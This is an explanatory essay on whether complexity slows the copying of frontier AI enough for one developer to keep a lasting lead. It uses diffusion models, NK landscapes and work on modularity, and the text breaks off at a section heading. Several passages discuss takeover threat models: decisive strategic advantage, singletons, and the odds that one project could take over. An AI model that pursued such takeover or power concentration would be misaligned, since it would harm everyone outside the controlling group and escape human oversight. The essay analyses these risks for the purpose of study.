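# Does technological complexity slow diffusion, so that a leading AI developer can keep a persistent lead?

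## The question and the argument behind it

Technology diffusion is the spread of a technology, or of the knowledge needed to make it, from those who have it to those who do not. In artificial intelligence (AI), the question is whether diffusion will let other developers keep up with the leader. A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, build the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models, which can write, program, answer scientific questions and do many other tasks. Some people expect one developer to take a permanent lead, because AI is getting harder to build and harder technologies are harder to copy. Others expect the knowledge to leak out, as it has with most technologies, and several developers to stay close together.

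The simplest way to measure a lead is in time. If a follower can do today what the leader could do eight months ago, the follower's calendar lag is eight months. A lead is persistent when the same developer holds it and the lag does not shrink from one generation of models to the next.

A persistent lead and a close race carry different dangers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, lists among its grand challenges a human takeover "by whoever controls superintelligence", meaning AI far beyond human ability. That danger is greater if only one developer has such a system. If several developers are level, the worry is that they will rush. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) argues that firms in a neck-and-neck race feel more pressure to release models without prudent safety measures. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher,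 wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) that "every month of lead will matter for safety too".

Both have a stake in the question. Anthropic sells frontier models and wants tighter limits on its Chinese rivals. Aschenbrenner later launched a hedge fund that invests in energy companies, chips and data centres, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Their worry about haste may still be right, but it concerns which outcome would be better, not how likely each one is.

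### The five premises

The case for a persistent lead through complexity runs as follows:

1. The more complex a technology, the longer rivals take to reproduce it.
2. Frontier AI is growing more complex in that sense.
3. Rivals have no channel that lets them get round the difficulty.
4. So the followers' lag behind the leader does not shrink.
5. A lead that lasts ends in a single winner.

Complexity here means the number of parts or decisions in a technology and how strongly they depend on one another. The dependence matters as much as the number. A rival can copy a thousand independent parts one at a time, checking each. But if every part works only when the others are right, a single wrong choice can stop the whole technology from working, and the rival may not be able to tell which choice was wrong.

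But complexity also slows the leader. If each generation of models is harder to build than the last, the leader takes longer to reach it, and a follower then knows that it can be built. The argument therefore holds only if complexity slows copying more than it slows inventing.

The claim about channels is the easiest of the five to refute, because one good channel is enough to do it. A rival who can hire the leader's engineers, steal its files or learn from its products does not have to solve the whole problem again. Anthropic believes that a durable lead is possible, but says in its paper that Chinese developers stay close by smuggling chips, renting computing capacity abroad and harvesting the outputs of American models. It asks the US government to stop them. In that version of the argument, the lead depends on the government closing channels that are now open.

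Suppose the first three premises hold. If rivals always need eighteen months to reproduce a new model, they stay eighteen months behind, and the lead persists even though copying has not become slower. Growing complexity would lengthen the lag, and better channels of diffusion would shorten it, so we need measurements to tell which effect is larger.

The last step of the argument, from a lasting lead to a single winner, requires that the leader can do something decisive with its lead. Otherwise, a company that stays six months behind for ten years is still a competitor, with six-month-old products to sell. Whether the leader can do something decisive in that time depends on how fast the technology is moving. A three-month lead makes the leader about 9% more capable than a follower if measured capability doubles every two years, but eight times as capable if it doubles every month.

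### Bostrom's question and Christiano's reply

The philosopher Nick Bostrom posed roughly this question in the fifth chapter of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he asked whether a single AI project would get to dictate the future. To do so, a project would need what he called a decisive strategic advantage. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a summary for an online reading group, gives the definition as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". A project with that advantage might form a singleton, Bostrom's term for a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve every major problem of global coordination. It could also have the advantage without forming a singleton, if it declined to use its power.

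Bostrom's answer depended on the size of the gap between the first project and the second. In his account, the main influence on that gap is how fast AI improves once it nears human level, a period he called the takeoff. The faster the takeoff, the wider the gap between projects that started almost together. A second project may begin its own takeoff before the first has finished and still be far inferior when the first reaches superintelligence. Grace's summary also lists how readily ideas diffuse, whether governments regulate the winner or seize its gains, and how easy it is to stay ahead once far enough ahead, but it does not list complexity. Bostrom also looked at past technology races, in which the leader was typically a few months to a few years ahead.

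Grace published a reply by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who argued that new technologies usually diffuse throughout the world, or in wartime within one country or coalition. A small group with a better technology still does further research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless the technology is good enough to make up for the group's size. The group also has a reason to sell the technology, because it is worth more when more people use it. That reason is weaker in wartime, when a sale may arm the enemy, but Christiano expected coalitions to share technology until at most a handful of factions remained. He concluded that anyone who expects AI to give one group such an advantage has to show how AI differs from other technologies.

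Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. A reader posting as diegocaleiro objected that this bar was too high, because a project could prevail by overpowering the world's armies, which are a small part of the economy, or by stealing what others produce. Christiano answered that a 10,000-fold gain would still leave the team with only a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought others were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to rob the world and get away with it. He did allow that if AI research suddenly became the most important resource, the revaluation could raise a company's share of the world's resources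 from 0.01% to 90%.

The calculation's billion-dollar budget is out of date. Companies are now investing hundreds of billions of dollars in the infrastructure to train and run AI, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. A developer spending $100 billion would need a hundredfold gain to reach the $10 trillion that Christiano's figures imply, which is still enormous but much less outlandish than the original ten-thousandfold gain. The rest of his reply does not depend on the size of the budget. Rivals have grown as well, and the incentive to sell is as strong as ever.

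Grace added another reason in her notes why selling matters. All the copies of an AI program could together be more capable than the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because different parties would control different copies and use them for their own ends. She called this the usual outcome for technological developments. A developer that sells access to its best model has the technical lead, but much of the resulting power goes to its customers.

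Complexity is one possible answer to Christiano's challenge, because it might keep AI from diffusing even if progress is gradual and no project makes a sudden jump. But complexity alone does not make AI unusual. Jet engines and advanced computer chips are complex too, and there is a record of how long other countries took to copy them. If complex technologies have generally spread slowly, a slow spread of AI would not be an exception, and Christiano's starting point would need amending. If they have spread about as fast as simple ones, the argument that AI will spread slowly must rest on some further feature that the other complex technologies lacked.

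In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo assumed gradual progress but still gave at least a 30% chance that one project would gain the ability to take over, because a leader can keep its own discoveries secret while using those that others publish. He later withdrew a central step of the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, explaining that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time, and that a lead in time tends to shrink when everyone speeds up.

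Transformer reports that after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, US policy circles came to believe that whoever reached human-level AI first would gain lasting dominance. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in his 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that because AI systems can eventually help build smarter ones, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" (quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*). Anthropic now holds that the United States and its allies may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months.

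These later claims are about countries, whereas Bostrom asked about projects. A country can be well ahead while several of its companies compete for first place. In Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, "a small number of AI labs", all American, are at the frontier. Evidence that China is behind is therefore not evidence that one developer is pulling away from the rest.

### How developers make a frontier model

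To match a leading developer, a rival would have to reproduce several stages of work. Developers begin with research, testing designs and training methods in experiments that use a great deal of compute, the computing capacity needed to develop, train and run models. They also gather text, images and other data from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out harmful or poor material. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this curation as sometimes labour-intensive, with sophisticated filtering methods.

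The next step is pre-training. A model is a network of simple processing units with connections of different strengths. During pre-training, it processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the connections whenever the model makes mistakes. The run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a very large set of learned numbers, called weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on suitable hardware without repeating the training.

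Developers then refine the model in post-training. They train it further on selected examples, then reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. People judge the outputs, or automatic checks test whether, for example, a program runs or a sum is correct. This stage needs less compute than pre-training but a lot of skilled labour. Finally, developers combine the model with other software, such as filters and web search, to make a product, which they keep updating after release. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

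Earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more training data, but since January 2025 a growing share of the improvement has come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. Developers therefore have more stages to get right, which gives some, but limited, support to the premise that frontier AI is becoming more complex. Having more stages does not show that they depend strongly on one another, and different developers sometimes carry out different stages of the same system, which suggests that at least some of the work can be done separately. Outsiders cannot easily check how interdependent the stages are, because developers disclose little about how they build their most advanced models.

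How much a rival can obtain without developing it depends partly on how the leading developer releases its model. The developer can keep the weights on its own machines and let customers send requests through a website or a programming interface, or it can publish an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. It cannot recall the weights after publishing them. A rival who downloads them has a working system to run, study and modify, but does not get the training data or the experience of what failed during development.

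Developers can also learn from closed models through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" so that the student picks up some of the teacher's abilities. This doesn't require access to the teacher's weights, and it can be very cheap. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly spent about $10,000 on fine-tuning its V3 model with outputs from its reasoning model R1. That figure excludes pre-training, which costs far more. Because distillation requires an existing teacher, it cannot directly push the best models further. It can bring a follower closer to the leader, but overtaking the leader takes other work.

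### Makers and users

The question and the argument both concern diffusion among makers, the organisations that can build a frontier model. Much of the public debate uses "diffusion" to mean adoption by users. Almost a billion people now use general-purpose AI, and in some places it has spread faster than many earlier technologies, though unevenly across countries. Almost none of those users could build a model. Either kind of diffusion can happen without the other. For example, every office in the world could use a technology that only one company knows how to make.

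AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the thesis of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that advanced AI will diffuse slowly, meaning that people and institutions will take a long time to put it to use. In Washington, according to Transformer, "diffusion" has come to mean exporting American hardware, software and standards as widely as possible, while China's AI+ Initiative aims to spread applications through its industries. Knowing how quickly AI will spread in any of these senses would not establish how long a rival developer would need to match the leader's best model.

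Open-weight models slightly blur the distinction between using a model and being able to build one. A firm that downloads such a model can run and adapt it without paying its maker, which an ordinary customer cannot do. Yet the firm may be unable to build the next model, and a persistent lead depends on that ability. Adoption also indirectly affects the race between developers. Customers' payments help finance the leader's next round of training, but a rival can use any customer account to collect outputs for distillation.

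## How to measure a lead, and what makes one last

Three useful measures of a lead are the calendar lag, the capability gap and the catch-up time. A follower can be close to the leader by one measure and far behind by another. The capability gap is the difference between leader and follower on a common scale of performance, such as a score that combines many tests. The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped improving today.

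Suppose the leader scores 60 on some scale, the follower scores 54, and the leader passed 54 six months ago. The gap is six points and the lag is six months. The catch-up time may differ from the lag, because the follower may cover those six points faster or slower than the leader did.

The three measures can move in different directions. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, imagines two countries that agree to pause their most advanced AI development while one is six months behind the other. Neither country's AI improves during the pause, so the capability gap stays the same. The calendar lag grows to 30 months after two years, because the follower is still where the leader was six months before the pause began. Meanwhile, both countries keep adding computing capacity, which shortens the time a follower that cheated would need to catch up with the paused leader. It would need 12 months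 if it cheated on the first day, but less than six if it cheated after two years.

The capability gap shows what the leader can do that the follower can't, but its size depends on how the scale is built, and ten points near the top may be much harder to gain than ten points lower down. The calendar lag mostly avoids this problem because it only requires tests that can place today's follower alongside the leader's older models, so it is the best of the three measures for judging whether a lead persists. A government or company needs to know the catch-up time before it decides to pause, but it has to rely on a forecast because nobody can observe the catch-up time unless the leader actually stops.

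### A simple model of copying

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, also sets out a simple model of how a lead changes over time. The model is about two countries, but the algebra works equally well for two companies.

The leader advances at a speed v, in units of capability per month. The follower has two ways to advance. Its own research adds a units a month, and copying from the leader closes a share d of the remaining gap each month. If the gap is G, the follower therefore moves at a + dG, and the gap changes each month by

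v − a − dG

Assume that the leader's research is faster than the follower's, so v is larger than a. When the gap is small, there is little to copy and the leader pulls away. As the gap widens, copying brings in more, until the follower is moving as fast as the leader. At that point v − a equals dG and the gap stops changing. Its resting size is

resting gap = (v − a)/d

The leader covers v units a month, so dividing the gap by v gives the lag in months:

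resting lag = (1 − a/v)/d

For the catch-up time, stop the leader. The gap now shrinks at a + dG a month. The follower's own research removes the same amount each month, but copying slows down because less and less remains to copy. Adding up the time the follower spends on each small piece of the gap, from G down to zero, gives

catch-up time = (1/d) ln(1 + dG/a)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Starting from the resting gap, this simplifies to (1/d) ln(v/a).

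Suppose a leader gains one unit a month, while a follower gains 0.4 units a month from its own research and closes 10% of the gap each month by copying. The gap settles at six units, where copying adds 0.6 units a month and the follower keeps pace, six months behind. If the leader stops, the follower still gains one unit a month at first, but copying adds less as the gap shrinks. The follower's pace falls to 0.7 units a month with three units left and to little more than 0.4 near the end, so it needs about nine months to cover ground that took the leader six.

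If the rate of copying halves to 5% a month, the resting gap doubles to 12 units, the lag to 12 months, and the catch-up time to about 18 months. In this model, slower diffusion makes a lead longer but doesn't make it grow without limit, because a wider gap always gives the follower more to copy. With copying at 10% a month, even a follower that did no research of its own would settle ten months behind. The lag grows forever only if copying stops altogether, in which case the follower in the example would fall another 0.6 months behind every month.

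A lag that stays at six months is a persistent lead. The leader keeps it because its own research is faster than the follower's, and it would keep some lead however quickly the follower copied. Copying alone can't put the follower ahead, because a follower that has caught up has nothing left to copy. But the follower will pass the leader if the leader's research becomes slower than the follower's own research and stays slower for long enough.

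The model also resolves part of a problem Kokotajlo found in his own argument, where he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose that both developers in the example double their research speed while copying still closes 10% of the gap each month. The lag falls from six months to about four, because the leader now covers the same distance in less time. But the leader also adds to the gap faster, so over the next two years the lag climbs most of the way back to six months. It stays short only if copying speeds up as well. If the rate of copying doubles too, the lag settles at three months.

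All of this takes the leader's speed as given, but a leader whose AI does much of its research may keep getting faster. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models two rival blocs and finds that this feedback, if strong enough, can widen the lead faster than diffusion narrows it.

### Where Gan's numbers come from

In Gan's main example, a follower is six months behind the leader and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. From these two figures and the leader's speed, Gan calculates that copying closes 10.6% of the gap each month and accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress.

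The 81% follows almost mechanically from two assumptions, the lag and the catch-up time, so it isn't a finding about how much AI developers learn from each other. A follower that keeps pace with a moving leader but would need twice as long as its lag to catch a stationary one must be relying heavily on copying, which fades as the gap closes. Gan took both assumptions from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals that the group calls tentative and drew up in about a week. Gan describes the resulting numbers as a scenario rather than estimates of what countries can do.

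The result also depends a great deal on the lag. AI Futures Project proposed a range of four to eight months. In the simple version of the model, with a 12-month catch-up time, copying supplies 94% of the follower's progress if the lag is four months and 58% if it is eight.

Gan's figures also imply a follower that seems too weak to be a serious competitor. At the same capability and date, its own research runs at 13% of the leader's full speed, which is what 1.7% of the leader's compute would achieve. The leader normally spends half its compute on research, and it could cut that share to 1% without ever being overtaken. Gan also tries some stronger followers, keeping the lag at six months. If the leader stopped advancing, a follower with half its compute and no copying would catch up in six months, and one with the same compute would catch up in 4.4 months.

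So knowing the lag is not enough to work out how much a follower copies. In the simple model, each of these followers is six months behind:

| Follower's own research, as a share of the leader's speed | Share of the gap closed by copying each month | Resting lag | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5% | 6 months | 7 months |
| 40% | 10% | 6 months | 9 months |
| 10% | 15% | 6 months | 15 months |

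If the leader prevented all copying, the first of these followers would fall behind by about another third of a month every month, and the last by nearly a whole month. Measurements of how far behind a developer is can't show which kind of follower it is without separate evidence about copying.

Gan also estimates the effect of slowing the follower. Halving the rate of copying, for example through better security at the leading companies, raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, as limits on its hardware might do, raises it to 13.5. These effects look small next to the doubling in the worked example, but Gan measures them from the gap on the first day, before it has had time to widen. In the worked example, halving the rate of copying immediately raises the catch-up time from nine months to about 11. It approaches 18 months only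 as the gap grows to its new resting size, and half of that growth takes more than a year. A leader that tightens its security would therefore see most of the benefit later, if its rivals didn't find other ways to copy in the meantime.

### How a follower can fall behind for good

Economists have used similar models since the 1960s to study why some countries stay poorer than others. Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, compared the technology in use with the best that anyone could use if new knowledge spread instantly. They focused on education, noting that better-educated American farmers had tended to adopt new methods earlier and suggesting that education made people better at judging which methods were worth trying.

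They offered two models. In the first, practice trails the best available technology by a fixed number of years, and more education shortens the delay. They thought this unrealistic, because people should adopt a new technique faster when they have more to gain from it. In the second, practice improves at a rate proportional to its distance from the best available technology, which is the same assumption Gan makes about copying. The best available technology grows by a constant percentage each year, and practice eventually grows at the same rate, so the proportional gap between them stays constant. That gap is larger when the best available technology advances faster and smaller when people are better educated.

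In this model too, the time lag behaves differently from the capability gap, because faster progress widens the follower's gap but shortens its lag. If practice closes 10% of its distance from the best available technology each year, and that technology improves by 2% a year, the technology settles 20% above practice and about nine years ahead of it. If the technology improves by 10% a year, it settles 100% above practice but only about seven years ahead.

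Benhabib and Spiegel (2005), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, asked what happens if copying gets harder the further a follower is behind. They compared the Nelson–Phelps model with a logistic model, in which a follower that is very far behind can't make much use of what the leader knows. The two models look almost the same when the follower is close to the leader, but they can lead to opposite outcomes.

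Let x be the follower's level of technology as a fraction of the leader's. In the Nelson–Phelps version, copying adds c(1/x − 1) to the follower's growth rate, where c measures how well the follower copies. This term grows without limit as x approaches zero. In the logistic version, copying adds c(1 − x), which can never exceed c. Suppose the leader grows by 10% a year, the follower's own research gives it 4%, and c is 5%. The follower then needs another six percentage points from copying to keep pace. In the Nelson–Phelps version, it gets them when its level settles at about 45% of the leader's. In the logistic version, copying adds at most five points, so the follower grows by at most 9% a year and its level relative to the leader's shrinks towards zero.

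The follower in the second case is still improving quickly, but it falls behind for good because the leader's six-percentage-point advantage in research is larger than the most that copying can add. If c were 8%, the same follower would settle at a quarter of the leader's level. The assumption that matters for a permanent lead is that the help a follower gets from copying has a ceiling, and that this ceiling is too low to make up for its slower research.

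Benhabib and Spiegel also explain the ceiling in terms of cost, using a model by the economists Robert Barro and Xavier Sala-i-Martin. A follower copies the easy things first, so copying gets more expensive as the follower approaches the leader. If copying becomes almost free for a follower that is far enough behind, any follower will eventually keep pace. If even the easiest copying has some minimum cost, a follower without the skills to hold that cost down may never keep pace.

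In a 2002 draft of the chapter, Benhabib and Spiegel tested the two versions on 84 countries between 1960 and 1995. They compared how much each country produced from its labour and capital (its productivity), and used average years of schooling to represent its ability to innovate and copy. The results favoured the logistic version. They estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to catch up with the United States in productivity. Of the 27 countries below that level, 22 did fall further behind over the next 35 years. By 1995 the threshold had risen to 1.95 years, and only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below it.

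That is decent but not very strong evidence that a ceiling on copying can exist. The researchers estimated the threshold from the same 35 years of growth they used to check it, and they said the check was not a formal test. Their first estimate also implied that schooling made a country slightly worse at innovating, so they calculated the threshold from a different version. When they used average schooling over the whole period instead of schooling in 1960, the data no longer clearly separated the logistic version from the alternatives. Stokey's (2014) theoretical model in *Catching up and falling behind* produces a similar pair of outcomes, in which some economies keep pace with the leading technology and others stagnate, depending on their policies and where they start.

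The bigger difficulty is applying this to AI companies. A country where most adults had never been to school was far from able to use US technology, whereas a company that already trains large models employs people who can read and understand the leader's papers. Something else might still keep it from catching up, such as having too few chips to use what it learns. But the countries that fell behind lacked something much more basic, so their record gives little reason to expect the same of a company that is six months behind.

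### What complexity would have to change

Complexity could affect a lead by slowing the follower's research, slowing copying, or limiting how much the follower can copy. The table shows the effect of each on the follower in the worked example, who started six months behind with a catch-up time of nine months.

| Effect of complexity | Resting lag | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| Halves the research speed of both developers | 6 months | 9 months |
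| Halves the follower's research speed only | 8 months | 16 months |
| Halves the rate of copying | 12 months | 18 months |
| Stops copying from ever adding more than half the leader's speed | Grows by about 1.2 months a year | Keeps growing |

If complexity slows everyone's research in the same proportion, it doesn't change the lag, because the lag depends on the ratio of the leader's research speed to the follower's. To lengthen the lag, complexity would have to slow the follower more than the leader, perhaps because the leader has a larger budget or more experience with earlier models.

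Slowing the follower's research but not the leader's has a limited effect on the lag. Even if the follower's research stopped completely, the lag would only rise from six months to ten. The catch-up time is more sensitive to such a slowdown, because a follower that has nearly caught up depends on its own research to close the remaining gap. Complexity might therefore be more useful to a leader that wants to pause than to one that keeps going.

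The claim that complex technologies are harder to copy most naturally means that complexity lowers the rate of copying. A single fall in that rate lengthens the lag only once. For the lag to keep growing, each generation of models has to be harder to copy than the one before. If the rate fell by 10% with each generation, the lag would eventually lengthen by about 11% each time, and a six-month lag would take six or seven generations to grow to a year. This assumes that rivals don't get better at copying.

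A ceiling is the only effect in the table that turns a single change into a lead that never stops growing. Complexity could create a ceiling if the parts of a technology depend so strongly on one another that a follower can't use any of the leader's newer methods until it has mastered all the earlier ones. The follower could then use less of what it saw as it fell further behind. Followers in AI have some protection because they can download an open-weight model and start from there instead of working through every earlier stage. How much that helps depends partly on how good the best open-weight model is.

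If complexity has slowed copying just once, the lag between developers should lengthen for a while and then level off, whereas if copying has reached a ceiling, the lag should keep growing from one generation to the next. Distinguishing the two would take several years of measurements, and even then a growing lag might only mean that copying was getting a little slower each year.

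## What technological complexity is and why it should hinder copying

A technology is complex, as the term is used here, if it has many parts that depend strongly on one another. People often also call a technology complex because it was hard to discover, or because it is expensive, large or new. All of these can keep rivals out, but they don't make a technology complex in this sense.

A technology can be hard to invent but easy to copy. A mathematician might spend ten years looking for a faster way to factor large numbers and end up with a method that fits on one page. A competent programmer who read that page could get the method working within days, because it has few parts and the page shows all of them.

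A jet engine's turbine blade is hard to copy, even though the principle behind it is in any engineering textbook. Hot gas pushes the blade, and the blade turns a shaft. But the gas can be hotter than the melting point of the metal, so manufacturers use special alloys, cast cooling channels inside the blade and coat its surface. These choices affect one another. A change to the channels alters how the metal sets in the mould, and a coating that suits one alloy may peel off another. A rival who knows the principle, or even has a finished blade to study, still has to find a combination of alloy, channels, casting process and coating that works.

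Complexity is also different from cost, scale and novelty. A warehouse with a million standard hard drives is large and expensive but not complex, because anyone who can install one drive can install the rest. The paper clip was simple even when it was new, and mechanical watches are complex despite being an old technology. If AI spreads slowly only because models cost so much to train, a rival with an equally large budget should be able to keep up. Complexity is supposed to slow down even a rival with that budget.

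### The NK model

Management researchers study interdependence with the NK model, which they borrowed from evolutionary biology. A design consists of N decisions, each with two options. Each decision's contribution to performance depends on the option the designer picks for it and on the options picked for K other decisions. The modeller draws each possible contribution at random between zero and one. The design's performance is the average of its N contributions.

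Suppose that a blade involved only two decisions, the alloy and the cooling channels, and that each affected the other. N is then two and K is one. With invented numbers, the four possible blades might look like this:

| Alloy | Channels | Alloy's contribution | Channels' contribution | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Simple | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| New | Simple | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Old | Fine | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
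| New | Fine | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

A blade made of the old alloy with simple channels has a performance of 0.5. Changing only the alloy or only the channels lowers this to 0.3, so a firm that tries one change at a time will keep the blade it has. To reach 0.8, the firm has to make both changes at once.

Researchers picture all possible designs as a landscape, in which neighbouring points differ by one decision and height represents performance. The old blade is a local peak because it performs better than all its neighbours, but a higher peak exists elsewhere. If K is zero, the landscape has only one peak, and a firm can reach it by settling each decision separately, which takes 100 tests for 100 decisions.

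The landscape becomes more rugged as K rises. When every decision depends on all the others, changing one randomly redraws every decision's contribution, so a design's performance is unrelated to that of its neighbours. Each design then has a one in N + 1 chance of being a peak, meaning that it outperforms all N of its neighbours. With 12 decisions, about 315 of the 4,096 possible designs are peaks.

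### Why a rival would struggle to match the leader

Rivkin (2000), in *Imitation of Complex Strategies*, used a model with the same two ingredients, the number of elements and their interactions, to study why competitors fail to match some successful firms even when everyone can see what those firms do. The model is about business strategy, but the decisions in it could equally be about engineering. Rivkin deliberately left out other barriers, such as scarce resources and strategic threats between competitors, so any protection the leader had in the model came from complexity.

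A rival might try to work out the best design for itself. Rivkin used the theory of NP-completeness to show that this problem is intractable. Every known method that always finds the best design becomes impractically slow as the number of decisions grows, and most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists. A hundred two-way decisions allow more than 10^30 designs, and a computer that tested a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all.

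But the leader can't calculate the best design either. It has a good design because it searched for a long time or had a lucky starting point, and it faces the same problem when it wants a better one. Intractability therefore protects the leader only against rivals who search for a good design without its help.

If the rival instead improves its own design step by step, it soon gets stuck on a low local peak, like the blade maker in the example. Levinthal (1997) found in *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes* that the peak a firm reaches depends partly on where it began. Two equally competent firms can therefore end up with different designs, one much better than the other, and neither firm can improve its design further by small steps.

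The rival could also copy the leader's whole design, but Rivkin found that small copying errors then carry large penalties. If the rival gets each decision right 99% of the time, its chance of copying 100 decisions without a mistake is 0.99^100, or 37%. With 300 decisions, the chance is about 5%. To have an even chance of getting all 300 right, it would need to copy each one correctly about 99.8% of the time.

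These figures make copying look harder than it often is, because a copy doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. If the decisions are independent, a copy with one mistake in 100 is about 99% as good as the original. The real damage comes from interdependence. In the NK model, a contribution survives copying only if the rival gets that decision right along with the K others on which it depends. At 99% accuracy, the chance of this is

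0.99^(K + 1)

A contribution that doesn't survive becomes a new random draw, so the formula also gives roughly the share of the leader's advantage over a random design that the copy keeps on average. The copy keeps 99% of the advantage if K is zero and 90% if K is ten, whether the design has 100 decisions or 300. The share falls to 37% for 100 decisions and 5% for 300 only when every decision depends on every other.

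A technology can have thousands of parts and still be easy to copy fairly well, as long as each part depends on only a few others.

### When the originator can repeat its success and rivals can't

A company that originates a successful strategy often has to reproduce it, for example when opening a second factory, and like its rivals it makes mistakes. In *Reproducing Knowledge*, Rivkin (2001) simulated an originator and rivals trying to reproduce the same strategy. The originator had better information than the rivals, but that information was still imperfect. Simple strategies were as easy for rivals to copy as for the originator to repeat, and very complex ones were equally hard for both. At moderate complexity, the originator could repeat the strategy much more easily than rivals could copy it. Researchers have since looked for the same pattern in patents.

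The formula above gives a similar result. Suppose that a design has 300 decisions, and that the originator gets each one right 99% of the time and a rival 90% of the time. On average, they keep these shares of the original advantage:

| Other decisions on which each one depends | Originator | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 90% |
| 10 | 90% | 31% |
| 24 | 78% | 7% |
| 99 | 37% | Less than 1% |
| 299 | 5% | Less than 1% |

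The originator's advantage over the rival is 9 percentage points when the decisions are independent. It peaks at 71 points when each decision depends on about 24 others, then shrinks to 5 points when every decision depends on all the others. If the rival's accuracy improves to 95%, the peak falls to 54 points and occurs when each decision depends on about 39 others. Rivkin also found that the most protective level of complexity varied with the originator's information advantage. This calculation is cruder than his simulation because it doesn't let either side correct mistakes.

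An AI developer can duplicate a finished model perfectly by copying its weights, but to build the next one it has to repeat the work of development, usually on a larger scale and with some new methods. Its knowledge of what worked last time should help, as it does in Rivkin's simulation. But more complexity doesn't always make a lead safer. If the work is so intricate that the developer couldn't reliably reproduce its own last success, it will probably have trouble building on that success too.

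### Modular designs

In *The architecture of complexity*, the economist Herbert Simon (1962) argued that it is much more efficient to build complex systems out of smaller sub-systems. He gave the example of two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Phone calls keep interrupting them, and whatever they are assembling falls apart when they put it down. Tempus builds each watch in one go, so he loses all his work on the current watch whenever the phone rings. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. She has to complete 111 assemblies per watch, but when the phone rings she loses only her work on the current assembly.

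If the chance of an interruption is 1% at every step, Simon calculated, Hora produces about 4,000 times as many watches as Tempus. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, notes for an MIT course on computer systems, explains why this figure is wrong and gives a corrected one. The watchmaker needs an average of 1/0.99 tries to add a part, and each new try means rebuilding everything up to that point. The expected number of steps to assemble k parts works out at

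100 × (1/0.99^k − 1)

Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps to finish a watch. Hora needs 10 to 11 steps for each assembly and 1,174 for the whole watch, so she is 1,973 times as productive. Simon's estimate of this ratio was off by a factor of two, but the error is too small to affect his point.

A modular design gives a copier the same advantage, because each mistake affects only one module. A rival that copies each of 300 decisions with 99% accuracy would have to make about 20 copies, on average, to get a perfect one. If the design consists of 30 independent modules of ten decisions each, and the rival can test each module separately, it would have to make only about 33 modules, on average, to get all 30 right. This assumes that the mistakes are random, because a rival that misunderstands a module will get it wrong every time.

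But the modules may have to be almost completely independent for copying to work. *The Dual Role of Modularity* (Ethiraj, Levinthal and Roy, 2008) simulated 100 firms whose designs each had 24 decisions, grouped into four modules of six. The firms first improved their own designs, and then the worst performers copied modules from the best. When the modules were fully independent, copying eroded the leaders' advantage. When just three of the 120 dependencies ran between modules instead of within them, the advantage persisted.

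That is a surprisingly small change, and it counts against Simon's hope that connections between sub-systems would usually matter much less than those inside them. The philosopher Paul Cilliers had already called this hope a little optimistic in his introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper, because the effects of such connections are hard to predict. But the simulated copiers had an important handicap, since they adopted any module that scored better than their own without checking its effect on the rest of the design. Ethiraj and colleagues justified this assumption by citing evidence that people find it hard to trade off one part of an organisation against another. A company that tests the finished product before adopting a new component would avoid at least some of these mistakes.

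The simulation also suggests that making a design very hard to copy slows the leader's own innovation. Firms whose dependencies ran at random across the whole design improved significantly less through their own innovation than firms with modular or nearly modular designs. In the model of leaders and followers from the previous section, interdependence would reduce both the rate of copying and the leader's own research speed. Nearly modular designs were the best compromise for the simulated leaders, since they allowed almost as much innovation as fully modular ones and were harder to copy.

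Pil and Cohen, of the University of Pittsburgh, agree that making a product modular helps imitators, but they propose that it also makes the innovator's search for improvements faster and more reliable. A leader with a modular product might then stay ahead by improving it quickly, even though rivals can copy each version.

IBM may have lost that race with its System/360 computers, whose modular architecture greatly sped up the development of new designs but also let other companies sell compatible devices in competition with IBM's own. IBM's dominance of computer hardware began to decline at about the time modular designs emerged. Ethiraj and colleagues conjecture that the two are connected, but the timing alone can't establish it.

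### Catching up without a perfect copy

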